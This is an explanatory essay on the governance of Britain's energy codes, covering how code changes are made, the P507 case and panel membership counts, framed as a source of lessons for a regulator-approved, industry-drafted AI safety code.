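# What Britain's industry-run energy codes can teach regulated AI safety standards

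## What are Britain's energy codes, and who answers for them?

Britain's energy codes are the detailed rulebooks of the gas and electricity markets in England, Scotland and Wales. They set out how a power station connects to the grid, what a supplier pays to use the wires, and what firms must do when a household changes supplier. Each code is an agreement among many firms. A firm that wants a licence to work in the sector must join and obey the codes that cover its business. The firms bound by a code are called its code parties.

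For most of the codes' history, those same firms have also drafted the rules. Panels drawn largely from the industry oversee proposed changes, and the energy regulator, Ofgem (the Office of Gas and Electricity Markets), approves or rejects the important ones. This arrangement is ending because the Energy Act 2023 transfers the panels' work to licensed "code managers". Ofgem's *Energy code reform* (2026), updated on 4 December, announces the regulator's decision to license the first of them.

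### From statute to licence to code

The codes are the bottom layer of a structure that dates from privatisation. The government privatised gas in 1986 and electricity in 1989, and a reform in 2000 created Ofgem, governed by the Gas and Electricity Markets Authority (GEMA). This history comes from *Appendix 2.1*, a legal background paper by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the competition regulator, which investigated the energy market from 2014 to 2016.

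Legislation, chiefly the Gas Act 1986 and the Electricity Act 1989, is the top level of the rules. It sets the broad aims and requires a licence for certain activities unless an exemption applies. The CMA's *Appendix 18.1* (2016) lists these activities: generating electricity, shipping gas, transmission (moving energy in bulk over long distances), distribution (moving it locally), supplying customers, running an interconnector to another country's network, and running the communication service behind smart meters.

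The licences sit below the legislation. Each carries standard conditions, which Ofgem can change, and some of these require the holder to keep a code in force, sign up to it, or comply with it. Ofgem chose to incorporate the codes by reference rather than copy their full text into the licences, so a short condition can bring in a rulebook of several hundred pages.

A code also has force as a contract. According to *Appendix 11.2* (2015), a CMA paper on the codes from an earlier stage of the same inquiry, each code rests on a multilateral framework agreement, and every newcomer signs an accession agreement that gives it rights and duties towards all the others. So in some circumstances one firm can act against another over a breach without waiting for the regulator. An electricity supplier entering the market in 2015 normally took on at least four codes with its licence. They covered imbalances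 between the power it bought and the power its customers used, access to the transmission network, access to local networks, and the registration of customers' meters. A scheme called Licence Lite let a newcomer avoid complying with these directly if it could find a larger supplier to partner with.

Code panels and Ofgem can both penalise firms. Depending on the code, a panel can remove a defaulting firm's vote on code changes or suspend services to it. Ofgem can go further because a breach of a code may also be a breach of the firm's licence, according to the *Consultation on reforming the energy industry codes* (2019) by Ofgem and BEIS, then the energy ministry. For a licence breach, Ofgem can impose a penalty of up to 10% of the firm's annual turnover, issue enforcement orders and, since 2014, order redress for consumers. *Part I Electricity Supply* of the Electricity Act 1989 caps the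 penalty and any compensation at a combined 10% of turnover. A penalty of that size is a serious threat to a large supplier with billions of pounds in turnover, even if Ofgem rarely goes near the maximum.

### What the codes govern

*Energy codes*, the public guide from the regulator Ofgem, currently lists twelve codes. *Governance of industry rules and energy system innovation* (Lockwood, Mitchell and colleagues, 2017) describes what most of them cover. The table lists the nine main codes and the body that an autumn 2025 version of the guide named for each.

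| Code | What it governs | Body named by Ofgem |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing and Settlement Code | Keeping electricity supply and demand in step, and charging firms for their imbalances | Elexon |
| Connection and Use of System Code | Connection to the high-voltage transmission network, and charges for using it | National Energy System Operator (NESO) |
| Distribution Connection and Use of System Agreement | Commercial terms and charges for local electricity networks | Electralink |
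| Grid Code | Technical standards for connecting to and using the transmission network | NESO |
| Distribution Code | Technical standards for planning and using local electricity networks | Energy Networks Association |
| System Operator Transmission Owner Code | Dealings between the system operator and the companies that own the transmission lines | NESO |
| Retail Energy Code | Retail processes, including switching supplier | Retail Energy Code Company |
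| Smart Energy Code | Rights and duties of the firms involved in smart metering | Smart Energy Code Company |
| Uniform Network Code | Access to the gas pipelines, and the duties of their users | Joint Office of Gas Transporters |

The other three are a version of the gas code for independent pipeline companies, a security standard for the electricity transmission system, and a new code for carbon capture and storage networks.

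### Who answers for what

The codes vary more than the right-hand column of the table shows. Network companies own some of them and the code parties own others. The code administrator, which handles a code's paperwork, meetings and consultations, may be a network company, a body set up for the job, or a contractor working for profit. The industry's trade association, Energy UK (2025), pointed out one awkward result in its response to an Ofgem proposal on data standards. Several codes have a single licensed organisation with a duty to maintain them, so Ofgem can put a new obligation on that organisation. But all suppliers share the duty to maintain the Retail Energy Code, so Ofgem proposed to write the new obligation into every supplier's licence, although a single supplier could have put forward the necessary change.

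At the time of the CMA's inquiry, Ofgem, the regulator, could change a licence but could not directly rewrite a code, apart from a narrow power over the security of gas supplies. The energy ministry designated the first version of a code and after that had no say in its text, short of new legislation. Ofgem did use licence conditions to set common procedures and the code objectives, which are the written aims against which a panel must judge each modification (a formal proposal to change a code). According to *Appendix 11.2*, these were meant to stop one category of firm from changing the rules to suit itself at the expense of the market as a whole.

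It is clear who must obey a code, but much less clear who is responsible when a code is out of date or badly drafted. In *Appendix 10.4* (2016), its paper on reforming the system, the CMA observed that panels and administrators were essentially private bodies without licences. Ofgem had little power to direct them or to punish them for allowing a change to be delayed. It could have pursued the licensed companies that employed the panel members, but the CMA thought this would be very difficult. A supplier could be fined heavily for breaking a rule, while the people who had failed to update it faced no comparable penalty.

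### Why the industry holds the pen

Industry drafting began as a continuation of engineering practice. The Grid Code and the Distribution Code existed before privatisation and contained what the industry had learned about operating standards. National Grid, which had owned and run them, carried on doing so. The codes that deal mainly with money came later, as ministers and regulators opened the markets to competition, and they inherited a method that had suited voltage limits and connection standards. According to the CMA's *Appendix 10.4*, the area under industry-led rules had expanded dramatically since privatisation, but the general approach to regulating it had never changed.

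The most obvious reason for leaving the drafting of the codes to industry was its knowledge. Policymakers believed that the firms understood the technical detail better than a ministry or regulator could, and the CMA broadly agreed, finding that industry participants held the large majority of the expertise needed to propose and assess changes. But the CMA also attributed part of this gap to the delegation itself. Because the industry owned the codes, no public body had ever needed to understand them in detail. Ofgem mostly dealt with code changes one at a time, when they arrived for approval, and built up its expertise in pieces.

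Industry control of the codes was also meant to reassure investors. A power station or a network takes decades to pay for itself, and investors want a higher return if they fear that a regulator may change the rules arbitrarily. In theory, Lockwood and colleagues explain, letting the industry control changes to the codes reduces that risk, which makes capital cheaper and eventually benefits consumers. They are sceptical. They note that nobody had systematically tested whether delegation lowered the cost of capital, and their own rough check points the other way. Ofgem gained the power to lead reviews of the codes in 2010, which should have worried investors if the theory were right. But the return that Ofgem allowed local electricity networks on their capital fell from 5.55% in its 2004 decision to 3.76% in its 2014 one.

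That check is weak evidence. Interest rates dropped sharply after the financial crisis, as the researchers acknowledge, and the percentages are Ofgem's estimates of a fair return, since the companies keep their actual costs of capital confidential. The new power was also modest, so although it had no visible cost for investors, the check doesn't show what a large increase in the regulator's control would do.

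Workload was another reason to keep the full text of the codes out of the licences. Ofgem has a statutory duty to consult every time it changes a licence condition, and technical rules change constantly. The CMA pointed out that including the full text could have severely strained Ofgem's resources.

Gemserv, a company that administered several codes, told the inquiry that common rules make the terms of trade transparent and keep firms from competing by lowering their standards. That is a good argument for having codes, but it would hold just as well if a public body wrote them.

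### Self-authored regulation

Lockwood and colleagues call the British arrangement a "double delegation" because the government delegated to the regulator, which then delegated to the industry. They regard this as unusual. Most countries also delegate detailed energy rules to a body outside government, but usually to the network operator, which is often publicly owned. In Denmark, for example, the state-owned operator Energinet handles changes to the rules and consults on them, and the economic regulator gives final approval.

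People often describe the British codes as self-regulation, and the CMA itself used the phrases "limited" and "constrained" self-regulation. Lockwood and colleagues prefer "self-authored regulation", meaning binding rules drafted by the firms they bind and backed by the state. The distinction matters because firms can decline to adopt voluntary standards or later abandon them, usually with no consequence beyond embarrassment, whereas an energy company cannot leave a code and continue in business on the same terms. Even acting together, the companies cannot make a material change to a code without Ofgem's consent. Only minor changes can go through the self-governance route, where the panel makes the final decision.

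State backing means the rules can be enforced against a firm that dislikes them. It also means that if a group of firms gets its preferred wording into a code, that wording has public authority behind it, including against the group's competitors. This raises the worry of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Lockwood and colleagues think it unlikely that any one company could write itself a private advantage, since all the others take part too. They are concerned that established firms could act together to make entry harder for newcomers, a possibility the economist George Stigler raised in 1971.

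Ofgem's veto is meant to prevent this, but it only works if Ofgem can tell a slanted proposal from a sound one. In 2017 Ofgem was deciding on about 100 modifications a year, on subjects where the firms often knew more than it did. It can demand information from licence holders, but according to Lockwood and colleagues the firms tend to present it in ways that favour themselves. This kind of capture is called informational capture, and it arises because the regulator depends on the firms for its facts and analysis. It can happen without bribery, lobbying or bad faith, because an official who sees only the options that the industry has analysed will approve one of them. Both kinds of capture are risks of the design, and showing that either has occurred requires evidence about particular panels and particular changes.

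### The question for AI

Companies that build the most advanced AI models, often called frontier AI, write their own safety frameworks. Each framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and what it does when it finds them. These frameworks are therefore closer to voluntary self-regulation than to an energy code, although some governments have begun to attach legal duties to them.

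A regulator short of specialists might well ask frontier AI companies to write detailed safety rules and keep the power to approve them, because the companies know their models better than any official does and the technology changes faster than legislation. The result would be an AI safety code, a binding code drafted by those companies and approved by a statutory regulator. It would be self-authored regulation as Lockwood and colleagues use the term, and the reasons for it would closely resemble those Britain accepted for energy. Their work and the CMA's concern only gas and electricity, so any lessons for AI are inferences from their findings and have to allow for the differences between the two industries. Britain has more than thirty years of experience with the energy version. What would that record lead us to expect if AI companies drafted binding safety rules and a regulator approved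 them?

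## How does a change to a code become binding?

A change to an energy code begins as a proposal, usually from a single firm, and takes effect when a licensed company alters the text on Ofgem's direction. Before then, a panel decides how to handle the proposal, an industry group works out the details, other firms can comment, and the panel votes. The CMA described this process in 2015 in *Appendix 11.2: Codes and regulatory governance*. Ofgem has since altered some steps, but panels still followed the same basic sequence in 2026.

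### The ordinary route

Each code has its own list of who may propose a modification, which can include the code parties, the network owner, consumer bodies and other organisations that Ofgem designates. In 2015 the Grid Code and the Distribution Code were stricter than the rest. A generator that wanted to change the Grid Code could only suggest the change to National Grid, which then decided whether to propose it. National Grid received 57 suggestions over six years and took up 41 of them. The CMA pointed out that a network owner has no incentive to propose a change that would cost it money, but doubted that the restriction did much harm to competition.

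The proposer sends a form to the code's secretary, who usually works for the code administrator. The form must explain why the change would help achieve the code objectives, and the secretary can refuse a proposal that omits required information. Since 29 May 2026, proposers have also had to assess how much priority their change deserves, under rules that Ofgem wrote into eleven codes at once. The panel then puts the proposal in a priority category, based partly on how well it fits the Strategic Direction Statement, Ofgem's annual statement of the changes it wants the codes to deliver.

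At its first discussion of a proposal, the panel decides how to handle it and leaves the merits for later. If the subject overlaps with an Ofgem-led review, the panel must put the proposal on hold. It can merge proposals that address the same problem. It also considers whether the change qualifies for a quicker or lighter route, and whether to send it straight to consultation or have a workgroup study it first. Panels almost always choose a workgroup.

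A workgroup is a small body, mostly of people from the industry, that researches the change and writes the draft modification report under binding terms of reference set by the panel. Several codes call for at least five members with relevant experience, but in practice membership depends on who can spare the time. In 2015, only the Balancing and Settlement Code required workgroup members to be impartial. Under the other codes, a supplier's employee could help estimate what a change would cost suppliers with no duty to set the employer's interests aside. Only the Connection and Use of System Code required an independent chair and allowed the panel to remove a member who was obstructing the work. The CMA saw that a panel could use workgroups to stall a change or favour one set of firms, but it found no evidence that any panel had done so.

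The workgroup can also draft alternatives to the original proposal. The Code Administration Code of Practice, a set of principles that Ofgem developed with code users, sets no limit on the number of alternatives and makes administrators responsible for ensuring that workgroups develop them as thoroughly as the original. Where a code conflicts with these principles, the code prevails. In 2015, for example, the Balancing and Settlement Code allowed only one alternative for each proposal, and under the Connection and Use of System Code the workgroup's chair could decide alone to drop one. These limits matter because Ofgem can approve an alternative in place of the original, but on the ordinary route it cannot write one itself.

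Next the administrator sends the draft report to the industry for comment. The code of practice sets a default comment period of at least 15 working days, or at least five for an urgent change. Any interested party may respond. The consultation must address costs unless that would cause unnecessary delay. If the workgroup makes a material change to the legal text, the new wording must also go out for comment.

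The panel then settles the final modification report and votes on whether to recommend approval or rejection. The report goes to Ofgem with that recommendation, an assessment against the code objectives, a proposed start date and an assessment of the effect on greenhouse gas emissions. Under the Distribution Connection and Use of System Agreement, however, the affected code parties vote on the recommendation, and in 2015 the network companies made the recommendation on the Grid Code and the Distribution Code.

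### The code objectives as a test

The voters decide whether the modification would "better facilitate" the code's objectives, which Ofgem based on the statutory duties of the network companies. A panel member is not supposed to vote against a change on the ground that it would cost their employer money.

In practice the test allows wide discretion. In May 2026 the panel of the Balancing and Settlement Code considered postponing the elections for its own industry seats, since the reform was about to abolish the panel. Ofgem's *Decision to Approve Balancing and Settlement Code BSC P512* (2026) reports that the members agreed unanimously that postponement would serve objective (d), which is to promote efficiency in running the balancing and settlement arrangements. The decision was sensible, and the objective does cover it. But an aim as general as efficiency can support many conclusions, and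 the written assessment would read much the same if the members had decided first and then used the objective to justify their decision.

When the report arrives, Ofgem applies the same objectives but must also consider its own wider statutory duties, which include sustainable development. It can therefore reject a change that better facilitates the code's objectives. The generator RWE complained to the CMA that Ofgem had done this with P229, a proposal on the costs of energy lost in transmission. RWE also argued that Ofgem had approved P272, which required half-hourly settlement for larger business customers, despite evidence that it would reduce economic efficiency. The CMA called this a source of concern.

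RWE's complaint about predictability is fair, since a firm that has satisfied the published test wants to know that the test decides the matter. It is less convincing as an argument for confining Ofgem to the code objectives, which come from the duties of network companies and omit some of what Parliament told Ofgem to consider. If Ofgem could not apply its wider duties at this stage, nobody else in the process would be responsible for doing so.

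Ofgem has no statutory deadline for its decision. At the time of the CMA's paper, it had set itself a non-binding target of deciding 90% of cases within 25 working days. It could also decline to decide. If the final report doesn't give Ofgem enough information to decide, it can use its "send back" power to return the report to the panel or the network company for clarification or further analysis. It gained this power in the code reforms of 2010 and 2013. Ofgem may also do the missing analysis itself, if it has the staff and the data.

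After a change is approved, Ofgem directs the responsible licensee, normally a network company, to write it into the code in line with the date in the report. The administrator or another delivery body then does the practical work, such as changing the central computer systems. In 2015, none of the codes had a general deadline for this stage.

### The other routes

Most of the remaining routes shorten the ordinary one or change who makes the decision. The table adapts a summary in *Codes and regulatory governance* and gives the fast-track and urgent routes separate rows.

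| Route | Initiates | Develops | Decides | Implements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Code party or other eligible proposer | Workgroup and panel | Ofgem | Network company and delivery body |
| Self-governance | Code party or other eligible proposer | Workgroup and panel | Panel | Network company and delivery body |
| Fast-track self-governance | Code party or other eligible proposer | No separate stage | Panel, unanimously | Network company and delivery body |
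| Urgent | Code party or other eligible proposer | Panel and industry, on a timetable Ofgem accepts | Ofgem | Network company and delivery body |
| Significant Code Review | Ofgem | Ofgem, then usually workgroup and panel | Ofgem | Network company and delivery body |

**Self-governance.** A change qualifies for this route if it does not discriminate between classes of code party and has no material effect on four things:

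- present or future customers
- competition in the industry
- sustainable development or security of supply
- the code's own governance and modification procedures

Under the 2015 arrangements, a majority of the panel had to decide that the change qualified, and Ofgem could disagree. If Ofgem accepted the classification, the proposal went through the usual consultation and the panel's vote was final. An affected party could still appeal to Ofgem, arguing that the outcome unfairly prejudiced it or did not better facilitate the code objectives. Ofgem could then uphold the panel's decision, send the matter back or make the decision itself.

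Ofgem wanted panels to use self-governance more. In 2015 it said that at least 30% of modifications since its 2013 reforms had taken that route, which was fewer than it had hoped. The next year, Ofgem's *Code Governance Review (Phase 3)* (2016) required the industry to explain why a change was material enough to need Ofgem's consent, whereas previously it had to explain why a change was not material. This probably reduced Ofgem's workload more than it sped up changes. Data that the administrators gave the CMA showed that self-governance changes were not, on average, implemented significantly faster than ordinary ones.

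**Fast-track self-governance** is for housekeeping changes. The change must meet the same criteria and also concern only matters of fact, and the panel must be unanimous. It can then go into the code without passing through the other stages. The CMA found no self-governance procedure of either kind in the Grid Code or the Distribution Code, because their panels did not decide on modifications. According to Ofgem, the Grid Code had a fast-track procedure by April 2026, but the Distribution Code still did not.

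Ofgem grants urgent status, normally at the panel's request, when a proposal is linked to an imminent or current problem that may have a significant commercial impact on firms, consumers or others, have a significant impact on the safety and security of the energy systems, or cause a code party to break the law. These criteria were essentially the same in 2015 and in late 2025. An urgent proposal can skip or shorten any part of the ordinary procedure, but Ofgem still has to approve the change itself. Few proposals qualified at the time of the CMA's inquiry. Proposers may now have slightly more reason to ask for urgent status, because urgent proposals are exempt from the 2026 priority ranking. One respondent to Ofgem's consultation warned that proposers might label their changes urgent to avoid the ranking. Ofgem kept the exemption, reasoning that urgent status is for problems that need immediate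 action.

Ofgem can start a change through a **Significant Code Review**. According to its guidance at the time of the CMA's inquiry, the main triggers were new obligations under European law and government policies that legislation had not fully put into effect. The issue also had to be significant for Ofgem's statutory duties, and code changes had to be the main way to fix it. Ofgem would normally consult for six weeks before opening a review. During a review, the panels had to set aside other proposals on the same subject, unless they were urgent or Ofgem exempted them. Ofgem aimed to reach its conclusions within twelve months and could then direct a network company to propose the changes it wanted.

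### A veto without a pen

In 2015 Ofgem could not rewrite a code itself, so even the conclusions of a Significant Code Review had to go through the ordinary process for changing a code. Ofgem could prevent the network company from withdrawing the resulting proposal, but it could not control how a workgroup developed it or set a binding timetable. The industry could also draft competing alternatives. When Ofgem reviewed the charges that electricity firms pay for their imbalances, the Balancing and Settlement Code panel recommended rejecting the resulting modification and preferred an alternative from RWE.

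The Energy Act 2011 created the exception for gas supplies. It let Ofgem direct the operator of the national gas pipelines to change the Uniform Network Code where the change would make a gas supply emergency less likely, shorter or less severe. Ofgem could then run the drafting and consultation itself. Ofgem used this power to amend the code, and the CMA thought the arrangement appropriate because security of supply was a clear policy choice by the government. If the industry had controlled the process, it could have reopened the question of whether the policy was worthwhile.

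Outside that exception, Ofgem could only approve the industry's original proposal, approve an alternative the industry had put forward, reject everything or send the report back. This veto protects well against bad changes, but it is much less useful when the existing rule is the problem, because rejecting a weak amendment leaves the old text in place. The same would presumably be true of an AI safety code on these terms. The regulator could stop companies from loosening a testing requirement, but it would have difficulty tightening one if none of the options before it did so.

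Ofgem has since gained more power over code changes. Its 2016 reforms allowed it to raise a modification itself after a Significant Code Review, or to lead the development of the change from beginning to end. The Energy Act 2023 then gave it temporary powers to amend the codes directly in preparation for the new system, and it used these to write the 2026 priority rules into the eleven codes. Twenty-eight respondents commented on the draft, but no panel had a vote on it. The description of Ofgem as a regulator that can veto changes but not write them was accurate in 2015, but has become steadily less so since 2016.

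### Appeals, and why the panel's vote counted

A firm that loses can challenge Ofgem's decision. The Energy Act 2004 gave parties who are "materially affected" by certain code decisions a right of appeal to the CMA. In 2015 the right covered most of the commercial codes but not the Grid Code, the Distribution Code or the System Operator Transmission Owner Code. *Code Manager Licence Conditions and Code Modification Appeals*, a consultation of May 2025, proposed extending it to the Retail Energy Code, which was also excluded at the time. A firm could also ask the High Court for judicial review under any of the codes, but the court mainly considers whether the regulator acted lawfully, so a supplier that thought Ofgem had got the economics wrong would have preferred to appeal to the CMA.

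Under a government order of 2014, nobody could appeal to the CMA against an Ofgem decision that agreed with the panel's majority recommendation. For example, a panel might vote seven to three for a change that would hurt small suppliers. Those suppliers could not appeal if Ofgem approved the change, but the firms that wanted it could appeal if Ofgem rejected it.

The panel's vote was formally only advice, but this rule gave it legal weight. If Ofgem followed the panel, its decision could not be appealed to the CMA; otherwise, it risked having to defend its reasoning before another expert body. The rule had a practical justification, since it kept a dissatisfied minority from reopening every decision on which the industry and the regulator agreed. But it offered the least protection when a panel majority favoured its own interests and the regulator failed to notice, which is when capture would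 do the most damage. It is hard to establish how far the rule influenced Ofgem's decisions, though it did not stop Ofgem from overruling a unanimous panel in 2026.

### P507: a rejected original and an approved alternative

That case concerned modification P507 to the Balancing and Settlement Code. The electricity recorded by a region's meters does not exactly match the amount the region used, so the settlement system spreads the difference among suppliers by adjusting the metered volumes. It makes larger adjustments for types of customer that are more likely to be a source of error. The weights that set each type's share are called scaling factors.

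Britain began moving to a new system of half-hourly settlement on 22 September 2025, and the scaling factors changed on the same day, including for customers who had not yet moved. Some suppliers objected that the new method took too little account of the size of each customer group and was disproportionately hard on very large sites connected at extra high voltage. The energy company Drax raised P507 on 9 December to restore the old factors, backdated to 22 September, for half-hourly customers who had not yet moved.

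The panel met on 11 December and unanimously recommended urgent treatment. It also agreed to put forward an alternative that would restore the same factors, but only from the date of implementation. The request reached the regulator the next day, and Ofgem's *P507 decision to grant urgent status* (2025) is dated 15 December. Ofgem accepted the commercial-impact ground, citing Drax's estimate that the change was costing affected suppliers across the industry a total of £10 million to £15 million a month. It took no view on the proposal's merits, but told the panel that it expected the final report to include a "robust and credible estimate" of the costs, implying that the proposer's own figure would not be enough. The timetable allowed the ordinary minimum of 15 working days for consultation and compressed the later steps into about a week.

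On 19 January 2026 the panel concluded that both versions would better facilitate two of the code's objectives, including efficiency, but preferred the original. It unanimously recommended approving the original and rejecting the alternative. According to Ofgem's *P507 Balancing and Settlement Code (BSC) proposed changes*, Ofgem instead rejected the original, to avoid applying regulatory rules retrospectively, and approved the alternative with effect from 5 May. Drax's *Ofgem to amend half-hourly ‘Group Correction Factors’ from 5 May 2026* (2026) gives 2 April as the decision's publication date.

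The panel thought a backdated correction would better facilitate the objectives, but Ofgem, applying the same objectives, thought that on balance it would not. About seven and a half months passed between the change in the factors and their reversal, so at Drax's estimated rate roughly £75 million to £110 million was at stake. The true figure may be lower, because Drax was asking for the change and the number of affected customers should have fallen as more of them moved to the new system. With that much money involved, the start date mattered as much as the factors. Backdating would have given money to suppliers who had paid too much and taken it from others who had only followed the rules in force at the time.

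The veto worked in P507. Ofgem rejected the version that the whole panel wanted, on a principle that protected firms outside the group asking for the change. It could do so without leaving the disputed factors in force because the panel had also put forward a version without backdating. If the panel had put forward only the original, Ofgem would have had to accept the backdating, leave the disputed factors in force, or send the report back and wait. Because Ofgem departed from the panel's recommendation, an affected supplier could also have appealed to the CMA, under the appeal rule as the CMA describes it.

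Even with urgent treatment, nearly five months passed between the proposal and the new start date. More than ten weeks of that fell between the panel's vote and Ofgem's published decision, over twice Ofgem's old target of 25 working days.

### Which steps still apply in December 2026

The government and Ofgem are preparing to replace the panels, which have continued to process changes. Ofgem's *P511 Balancing and Settlement Code (BSC) changes* describes another urgent proposal, which the company Axle Energy raised in March 2026. The panel recommended treating it as urgent, and Ofgem agreed within two weeks and later approved the change.

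The Retail Energy Code will be the first to leave this system. On 4 December, Ofgem announced a code manager licence for the Retail Energy Code Company, which will take effect once the energy secretary formally designates the code. Ofgem hopes this will happen before the end of the month. The Balancing and Settlement Code should follow. Ofgem's *Energy code reform phase 1* (2026), published in September, confirmed that the code's panel would be abolished, though Ofgem had not yet decided whether to license Elexon as the code's manager.

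Much of the sequence will remain after the panels are gone. According to *Rewriting the rulebook*, a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, the new process still includes a consultation, alternative modifications, a self-governance route and a final report that goes to Ofgem for consent when a change is material. The code manager will write that report and make the recommendation that used to come from the panel's vote.

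## Do the large firms control the panels?

If Ofgem agreed with a panel's majority, nobody could appeal against the decision to the CMA, so it mattered who sat on the panels. In 2015 two teams counted the members, a few months apart. The CMA reported in *Appendix 11.2* that 23% of panel members worked for the six largest energy firms, and it saw no "fundamental bias" towards those firms. Lockwood and colleagues found that established companies held a majority on the panels for seven of the nine codes in their table. The two teams looked at much the same people but disagreed about which firms to count as established.

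### Two counts from 2015

In July, the CMA published a count of panel members with its provisional findings. Of the 116 members across ten codes, 27 worked for one of the six firms. Including former employees, the number was 33. The six held between 10% and 50% of the votes on each panel where they had a seat, which was never enough to carry a recommendation even if they all voted together. The CMA doubted that they often would, because they owned different power stations and had different commercial interests.

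This reasoning works for passing a change but less well for blocking one. On three panels, two for retail codes and one for the independent gas pipelines, the six large firms held exactly half the votes, which is enough to deny everyone else a majority.

Lockwood and colleagues used the panel lists of October 2015. They first counted nearly the same group, the large companies that both generate and sell energy, and found that it held between 8% and 50% of the seats. They then added the network companies, which own the wires and pipes. The table compares the two counts, and its third column adds the network owners' votes to the CMA's figures for the six.

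| Code | CMA: six largest firms, % of votes | CMA: six largest plus network owners, % of votes | Lockwood: large supplier-generators, % of members | Lockwood: large supplier-generators plus network companies, % of members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing and Settlement Code | 10 | 10 | 8 | 25 |
| Connection and Use of System Code | 44 | 56 | 36 | 55 |
| Distribution Connection and Use of System Agreement | 20 | 80 | 33 | 83 |
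| Grid Code | 15 | 65 | 15 | 65 |
| Distribution Code | 19 | 63 | 20 | 60 |
| Master Registration Agreement (electricity retail) | 50 | 83 | 50 | 75 |
| Supply Point Administration Agreement (gas retail) | 50 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Uniform Network Code | 18 | 64 | 17 | 58 |
| Smart Energy Code | not counted | not counted | 18 | 36 |

When the network owners are included, the CMA's data show that the established companies had a majority on every panel it counted here except the Balancing and Settlement Code panel. The smaller differences between the two counts come from method. For the Master Registration Agreement, the CMA counted the twelve-member board that handled changes, while Lockwood and colleagues counted a body of four. The CMA's 40% for the Uniform Network Code is the six large firms' share of the five seats filled by gas shippers. They held two of those seats, which gave them two of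 the panel's eleven votes, or 18%.

### Who is an incumbent, and who votes?

The Distribution Code sets technical standards for local electricity networks. The CMA counted three employees of the six largest firms on the code's sixteen-member panel. Lockwood and colleagues also counted three, on a panel of fifteen, but added six people from the network companies, which brought the total to 60% of the panel. The CMA listed the network companies' members too, but it was asking whether the largest suppliers and generators could shut out smaller rivals. Local network companies are monopolies, so they have no such rivals.

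Lockwood and colleagues accept that network companies are incumbents only in a special sense, since they don't face ordinary competition, but argue that they still have an interest in keeping things as they are. Whether that justifies counting them with the large suppliers depends on the proposal. Suppliers pay network companies to use the wires, so the two have opposing interests on charges. They might well vote the same way on a change that would make all of them replace old computer systems. The 60% is best understood as the share of members whose employers were already well established under the existing rules. It doesn't show how often those members voted together.

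The Balancing and Settlement Code panel raises a different problem, because "independent" has been used in different senses. The CMA used the word for any supplier or generator outside the six large firms, so an "independent generator" was still a company with money at stake. It classed six of the panel's twelve members as suppliers and generators, a category that could include former employees of smaller firms and consultants those firms had proposed. Lockwood and colleagues classed eight of the twelve as independent, and they seem to have meant people who did not work for a code party. One of the eight worked for Energy UK, the industry's trade association. Counting that person with the established companies would raise their share from a quarter to a third, still a minority. Some firms told the CMA that this panel was a good example of mixed membership.

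Some codes formally require industry members to act for the code as a whole and not for their employers. Lockwood and colleagues could not establish how anyone enforced this requirement, and they cite the supplier Good Energy, which thought members rarely followed it. Good Energy was a small firm with its own complaints about the codes, so its view is useful but not conclusive.

On three of these codes, parties other than the panel made the recommendation to Ofgem. The code parties did so under the Distribution Connection and Use of System Agreement, and the network companies did so on the Grid Code and the Distribution Code. A headcount of those panels shows who took part in the discussion but understates the network companies' power over the two technical codes. Electricity North West, itself a network company, told the CMA that the make-up of the technical panels had not changed since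 1990. The CMA agreed that these panels did not reflect the part smaller firms now played in the market, but still judged that panels in general struck a fair balance.

Both counts are eleven years old, so they don't show who sits on the panels today. The way members are chosen appears to have changed less. Utility Week, a trade magazine, reported in an article on the planned reform that the firms signed up to each code elected most of that code's panel members. The Balancing and Settlement Code still had elected industry seats in 2026.

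### Influence without a majority

Panels mostly vote on detailed analysis done by workgroups. Lockwood and colleagues, citing the CMA among others, say the large firms predominate more clearly in the workgroups than on the panels, because smaller companies often lack the staff and expertise to attend. They do not give a headcount for workgroups like the one for panels.

People who understand the codes are also scarce. IGov's *Codes Governance and Reform* (2015), a discussion paper by the University of Exeter research team to which Lockwood belonged, summarised a workshop that October with regulators, administrators and firms. The participants agreed that very few people in Britain really knew the codes and fewer still understood all of them. Those people worked for the administrators, on the panels or in the industry, mostly at big companies and at consultancies that advised smaller ones.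 If a proposal depends on a technical point, the person best able to judge that point probably works for a firm with an interest in the answer.

Consumer representatives could in theory balance this. In the October 2015 lists, consumers had six seats across the nine panels. One seat was vacant, and four panels had no consumer seat. Lockwood and colleagues say that the same one or two people filled these positions and were spread too thinly to be an effective counterweight. The workshop also found that panels often gave very sparse reasons for their recommendations, which made it harder for an outsider to check whether a panel had considered consumers at all. At the time, Ofgem was proposing that every panel have an independent chair, which only three of the nine had, and that every proposal form include a section on consumers.

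Large firms probably influence the panels most through the facts they supply. The best-documented case is P272, the proposal to settle larger business customers on half-hourly meter readings. In 2010 a sub-committee of the Balancing and Settlement Code panel estimated that the change would cost the industry about £35 million and bring benefits of £85 million over five years. A later workgroup consulted the firms on P272 itself and estimated costs of between £46 million and £199 million by the end of 2020, and benefits of between £71 million and £198 million. According to *Appendix 11.2*, the cost range was so wide mainly because suppliers submitted very different figures. The panel then recommended rejecting P272, citing the uncertainty about costs and benefits.

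The firms that would have to pay for the change therefore supplied the cost figures, and the spread in those figures became a reason to reject it. This does not mean anyone exaggerated. The CMA thought the older firms would face higher costs because their computer systems were older, so some of the spread was surely real. But Ofgem could not easily tell how much, because an outsider would have needed to know each supplier's systems well enough to challenge its estimate.

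Ofgem also told the CMA that some opponents of P272 had been less responsive than others in providing information for the assessment. The CMA found this unsurprising and said the burden of gathering the data might explain it, and possibly justify it. Ofgem's account covers a single dispute, and slow replies could be due to either tactics or workload. But it shows that opponents of a change could delay its assessment by answering late.

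The CMA was firmer about the panels themselves. It found no evidence that they delayed changes on purpose, and it had no reason to believe that they did. This finding deserves some weight because Cornwall Energy, a consultancy that helped prepare the CMA's case studies, had little reason to overlook obstruction by the large firms. By Centrica's account, it represented smaller suppliers in industry forums. But an objection raised to delay a change can look just like a sincere one. In the CMA's own case studies, timetables lengthened as parties made challenges and proposed alternatives that the CMA regarded as legitimate. The CMA expected this most where a change had large and uneven financial effects.

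### Why Ofgem stayed dependent

The CMA's *Appendix 10.4* explains why a regulator that mainly reacts to proposals does not build up the knowledge it needs to judge them. Ofgem dealt with the content of the codes mainly when it decided on a change that the industry had already developed or when it led a Significant Code Review. Deciding on finished changes taught it only about the parts of a code that somebody wanted to alter. If a rule suited the firms, nobody proposed to change it, and Ofgem had no occasion to study it. The CMA found that Ofgem had not examined some areas of the codes for years.

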